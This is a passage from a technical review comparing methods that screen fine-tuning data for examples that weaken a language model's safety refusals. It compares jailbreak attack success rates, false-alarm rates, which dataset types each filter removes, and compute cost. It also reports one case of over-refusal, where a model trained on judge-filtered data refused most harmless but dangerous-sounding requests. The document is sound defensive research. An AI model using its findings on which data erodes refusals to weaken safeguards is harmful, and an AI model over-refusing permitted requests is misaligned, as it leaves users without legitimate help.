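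Training on the unfiltered data gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.8% for Alpaca and 80.5% for Dolly. DataShield was the best filter, and LARF was fairly close. The gradient score found very damaging Dolly examples, but removing the fifth of examples it scored highest lowered the ASR by only nine points, so it evidently missed too many other harmful examples to protect the model.

Some of the paper's figures look unreliable. Parts of the filtering table are identical for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so only Llama-3.1-8B appears above. The figures for SEAL, the method that learns a weight for each example, look even less reliable. In 16 of 18 cases, the paper gives the same ASR for the examples SEAL ranked most dangerous and those it ranked safest. All 18 figures for the "safest" examples also match those Li and colleagues had published for SEAL's most dangerous examples. Somebody almost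 certainly copied them into the wrong table, so they don't show whether SEAL can pick out safe data. As a filter, SEAL came third on Llama-3.1-8B, with an ASR of 42.5% on Alpaca and 53.8% on Dolly.

SEAL did less well in other teams' tests. In the GradShield test with openly harmful answers, Hu and colleagues trained a model on SEAL's selection and got an ASR of 98%, the same as with no defence. In their filtering test, Li and colleagues trained the two Llama models on coding, medical and maths data after each method had removed a fifth of it. The ASR averaged 19.3% after random removal, 17.3% with LARF, 20.5% with SEAL and 20.6% with the two-anchor gradient score. SEAL and the gradient score did slightly worse than random removal, though gaps of about a point are probably noise.

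Reddy and colleagues also tested the two-anchor score, using a much larger collection of anchor requests instead of the original ten. They compared it with their own filter and with an LLM judge, a language model that rated each example's safety from its text. Each filter removed a fifth of Tulu 3. The table averages the results over four models.

| Training data | ASR under GCG | ASR under ActorBreaker |
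|---|---|---|
| Full Tulu 3 | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| Random fifth removed | 37.4% | 43.7% |
| LLM judge | 35.3% | 42.6% |
| Two-anchor gradient | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| SafeTulu | 28.9% | 39.3% |

The two-anchor score performed poorly as a filter, or on broad bands, in four papers by other teams. Each team had its own method to promote and changed some details, but their agreement is hard to dismiss.

None of these papers compares SQSD, DataShield, GradShield and SimpleLoRIF with one another. Anyone choosing among the four has only the creators' claims that each method beats older ones.

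### Reading the text works better than expected

The argument for effect scores depends on data whose harm doesn't show in the text. A reward model that reads only the text nearly matched SQSD, which counts against that argument. On Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca, the reward model's top band gave an ASR of 70.2%, compared with 65.8% for the better version of SQSD, so a provider that only wanted to remove the worst fifth would have done slightly better with the reward model.

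The reward model was worse than SQSD at ordering the other examples. Its five bands in that setting gave 70.2%, 7.5%, 34.0%, 15.5% and 15.8%, while SQSD's fell steadily to 0.4%. Llama Guard has the same weakness in Zhang and colleagues' table, where the Dolly examples it rated safest did more damage than those it rated most dangerous. Content scores can find many of the worst examples, but those they rate safest may still weaken refusals.

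They may work partly because Alpaca and Dolly aren't entirely harmless. One of the Dolly examples that DataShield ranked as most dangerous gives advice on faking a fever by holding a thermometer near a lightbulb. He et al. removed openly malicious prompts before scoring, but the SQSD paper describes no such step. If a few hundred mildly bad examples fell in the reward model's top band, they could account for much of the damage. Removing them first and repeating the comparison would show how much an effect score adds.

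The two kinds of score aren't fully independent either. The SQSD team used the same reward model to measure safety when they looked for sensitive starting weights. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard both to rank the training examples and to judge the finished models' answers, which may have helped Llama Guard's ranking.

The LLM judge in the SafeTulu experiment looks much weaker, but the comparison was unfair to it. The judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the cutoff. This process removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, covering maths, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues take the even rates on maths as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content, but a simpler explanation is that nearly all the examples in the seven subsets had the same score and the draw removed about 15.5% of them. If so, the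 judge rated only about 5% of Tulu 3 as worse than the tied group, and nearly three-quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B with different amounts of data removed fit this explanation. With 5% removed, the judge did about as well as the gradient filter. The judge's lowest ASR under GCG was 35.0%, after removing 10%, compared with 30.3% for the gradient filter after removing 20%. So the gradient filter has an advantage, but mainly because it can still rank examples to which the judge gives the same score. A judge with a finer scale might narrow the gap.

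### Most flagged examples can be harmless

A screen that sounds very accurate can still flag mostly good examples. If a file of 10,000 examples contains 100 bad ones, a screen that catches 95% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 95 bad examples and 495 good ones. Only 16% of the 590 flagged examples are bad.

In general, if a share π of the file is bad, the screen's recall (the share of bad examples it catches) is *r*, and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then

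$$\text{share of flagged examples that are bad} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With the same screen, the share of flagged examples that are bad rises to 68% if a tenth of the file is bad and falls to 2% if one example in a thousand is. A customer whose file is entirely clean loses 500 harmless examples. The provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1% for half of the flagged examples in the original file to be bad.

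Most published scores also fall short of 95% recall with 5% false alarms. Reaching that level takes an AUC of about 0.99, if the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, influence functions separated good advice from bad with an AUC of 0.917. Under the same assumption, a threshold that catches 95% of the bad advice would wrongly flag 38% of the good advice. In the file of 10,000, it would flag about 3,800 examples, of which 95 are bad.

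The papers on SQSD, LARF, DataShield and SafeTulu report no false-alarm rate for ordinary data. To count false alarms, the researchers would have to know which examples would have weakened safety, and that requires something like the leave-one-out experiment, which takes too much computation to be practical. LARF, DataShield and SafeTulu remove a fixed fifth of the data. In a file with 100 bad examples among 10,000, this removes at least 1,900 good ones, no matter how accurate the score is.

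On ordinary data, where some examples are more harmful than others, the right cutoff depends on the model. In the SQSD experiments, removing the second-highest band would have been almost entirely a false alarm for Llama-2 on Alpaca, but keeping it would have been a serious miss for Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly. GradShield's first safety test at least avoids filtering files that do no measurable harm.

### Some customers lose more than others

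False alarms affect some datasets more than others. Luxi He and colleagues found that their score disproportionately flags lists, bullet points and maths problems. An online tutoring company or a recipe site could therefore lose a large part of its dataset, while a company whose answers are ordinary prose could lose little.

DataShield tends to flag long, open-ended answers. In Dolly, the examples it rates most dangerous come disproportionately from brainstorming and open questions, such as "What are your views on parenting?" The examples it rates safest are mostly classification, extracting facts from a passage, and answering questions from a supplied text. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in all three models. Filtering would therefore remove the examples most relevant to a writing assistant but few of those relevant to a document classifier.

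The gradient-size filter by Bach and colleagues would do nearly the opposite, since it tends to remove classification tasks and brief factual answers. A provider could therefore rate a file of one-word labels as very safe or very risky, depending on which score it uses. The evidence on short answers conflicts, so a provider shouldn't assume that either rating is right.

SimpleLoRIF's removals are harder to summarise. From Tulu 3, it removed 7.9% of one maths collection, 19.4% of another, and 31.9% of No Robots, a set of answers written by people. The high rate for No Robots may mean that the method tends to remove human-written answers, which would be a problem for a company training on answers written by its staff, but it could have other causes.

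Reddy and colleagues suggest that failed attempts to run code, arithmetic told as a story, and short direct coding tasks may be overlooked sources of harm. They stress that the evidence is only correlational, and parts of it are weaker than they sound. In one maths collection, the filter removed examples containing a Python error message at 1.71 times the collection's usual rate, but that rate was so low that it still removed only about 13% of them, less than the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 as a whole. The same is true of requests to write a Python function in another collection, where it removed about 16%. It removed about 30% of high-level discussions of software architecture.

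Losing the examples with error messages would matter to a company building a coding agent, because it would want its model to learn to recover from errors. In a typical removed example, the code fails, and the model identifies the error and continues.

### Measured losses of usefulness

When researchers measured usefulness, removing a fifth of the data usually reduced it only slightly. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Llama models' scores on coding, medical and maths tasks stayed within two points of their scores after random removal, whichever method was used to choose the examples to remove. GradShield and SafeTulu also caused only small changes in average scores.

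One exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 23.5% of school maths problems after Tulu 3 was filtered with the two-anchor score, down from 33.4% with the full data. The standard error of 4.9 points suggests that one of the three runs went badly, and the other three models showed no similar loss. Another exception was Llama-3.1-8B. After filtering with the LLM judge, it refused 73.5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 68.6% with the full data and 66.5% with SafeTulu.

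These tests rarely measure the skill that a filter is most likely to damage. Zhang and colleagues found that DataShield targets brainstorming examples, but they didn't test whether models trained on the filtered data became worse at brainstorming. The SQSD team didn't measure usefulness at all.

### Computing, preparation and access

The table compares what a provider needs for each method. It measures computation per example in forward passes through the model, with a backward pass adding the equivalent of about two more forward passes.

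| Method | Computing per example | Preparation for each model | Extra training for each file | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 1, on the filter's own model | None | None | Text only |
| LARF | Under 1 | Altering layers and counting refusals; 200 reference answers | None | Weights and activations |
| DataShield | Under 1 | 200 reference answers | None | Activations |
| Two-anchor gradient | About 3, using ten tokens of the answer | 20 anchor answers | None | Weights |
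| SQSD | About 6 | A harmful copy, a safe copy and a pilot run | None | Weights |
| SimpleLoRIF | Slightly over 1, on a small model | Gradients of 43,469 harmful answers | None | Weights of the small model |
| GradShield | About 3, only if the file fails a safety test | Gradient for one harmful request | At least one retraining if the file fails | Weights |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | About 3 | None | One run before scoring, plus fitting the curvature | Weights |
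| SEAL | Many passes | A set of safe answers | One run to learn the examples' weights | Weights |
| Trial run | No scoring | A safety test | One run for each slice and random seed | Ability to train and query |

SQSD takes about twice as much computing per example as other full gradient methods because it computes gradients at two starting points, one for each direction. Its preparation also takes the most computing. The harmful copy trains on 3,000 examples for ten epochs, the pilot run on 5,000 examples for ten epochs, and the safe copy for at least 7,000 steps of about eight answer pairs each. That adds up to at least 192,000 passes over an answer, roughly as much computing as scoring ten customer files of 10,000 examples each. A provider with thousands of customers per model could easily manage this, but one that hosts many rarely used models might not.

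SimpleLoRIF's preparation is fairly quick. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reported, one H100 GPU could process all 43,469 harmful answers in about 23 minutes.

Measured times differ more than the pass counts do. Zhang and colleagues scored 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama-3-8B on L40 GPUs. LARF took 10 minutes, DataShield half an hour and the two-anchor gradient score three and a half hours, each on one GPU. SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs. The gradient score was about 21 times slower than LARF, and the factor was 24 in timings by Li and colleagues. Computing and storing a separate gradient for every example is slow, while forward passes are easy to run in large batches. LARF's 10 minutes probably exclude the one-off search for the layer it uses.

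Memory differs less. LARF and DataShield needed about 16 gigabytes and the two-anchor score 31, so all three fit on a single 48-gigabyte card.

Providers have the weights of the models they serve, so needing access to weights is mainly a problem for everyone else. Zhang and colleagues list this need as a limitation of DataShield. A customer who wants to check a file before sending it to a closed model can run a content filter, pay for a trial job, or score the file with an open model and hope that the ranking also holds for the closed one.
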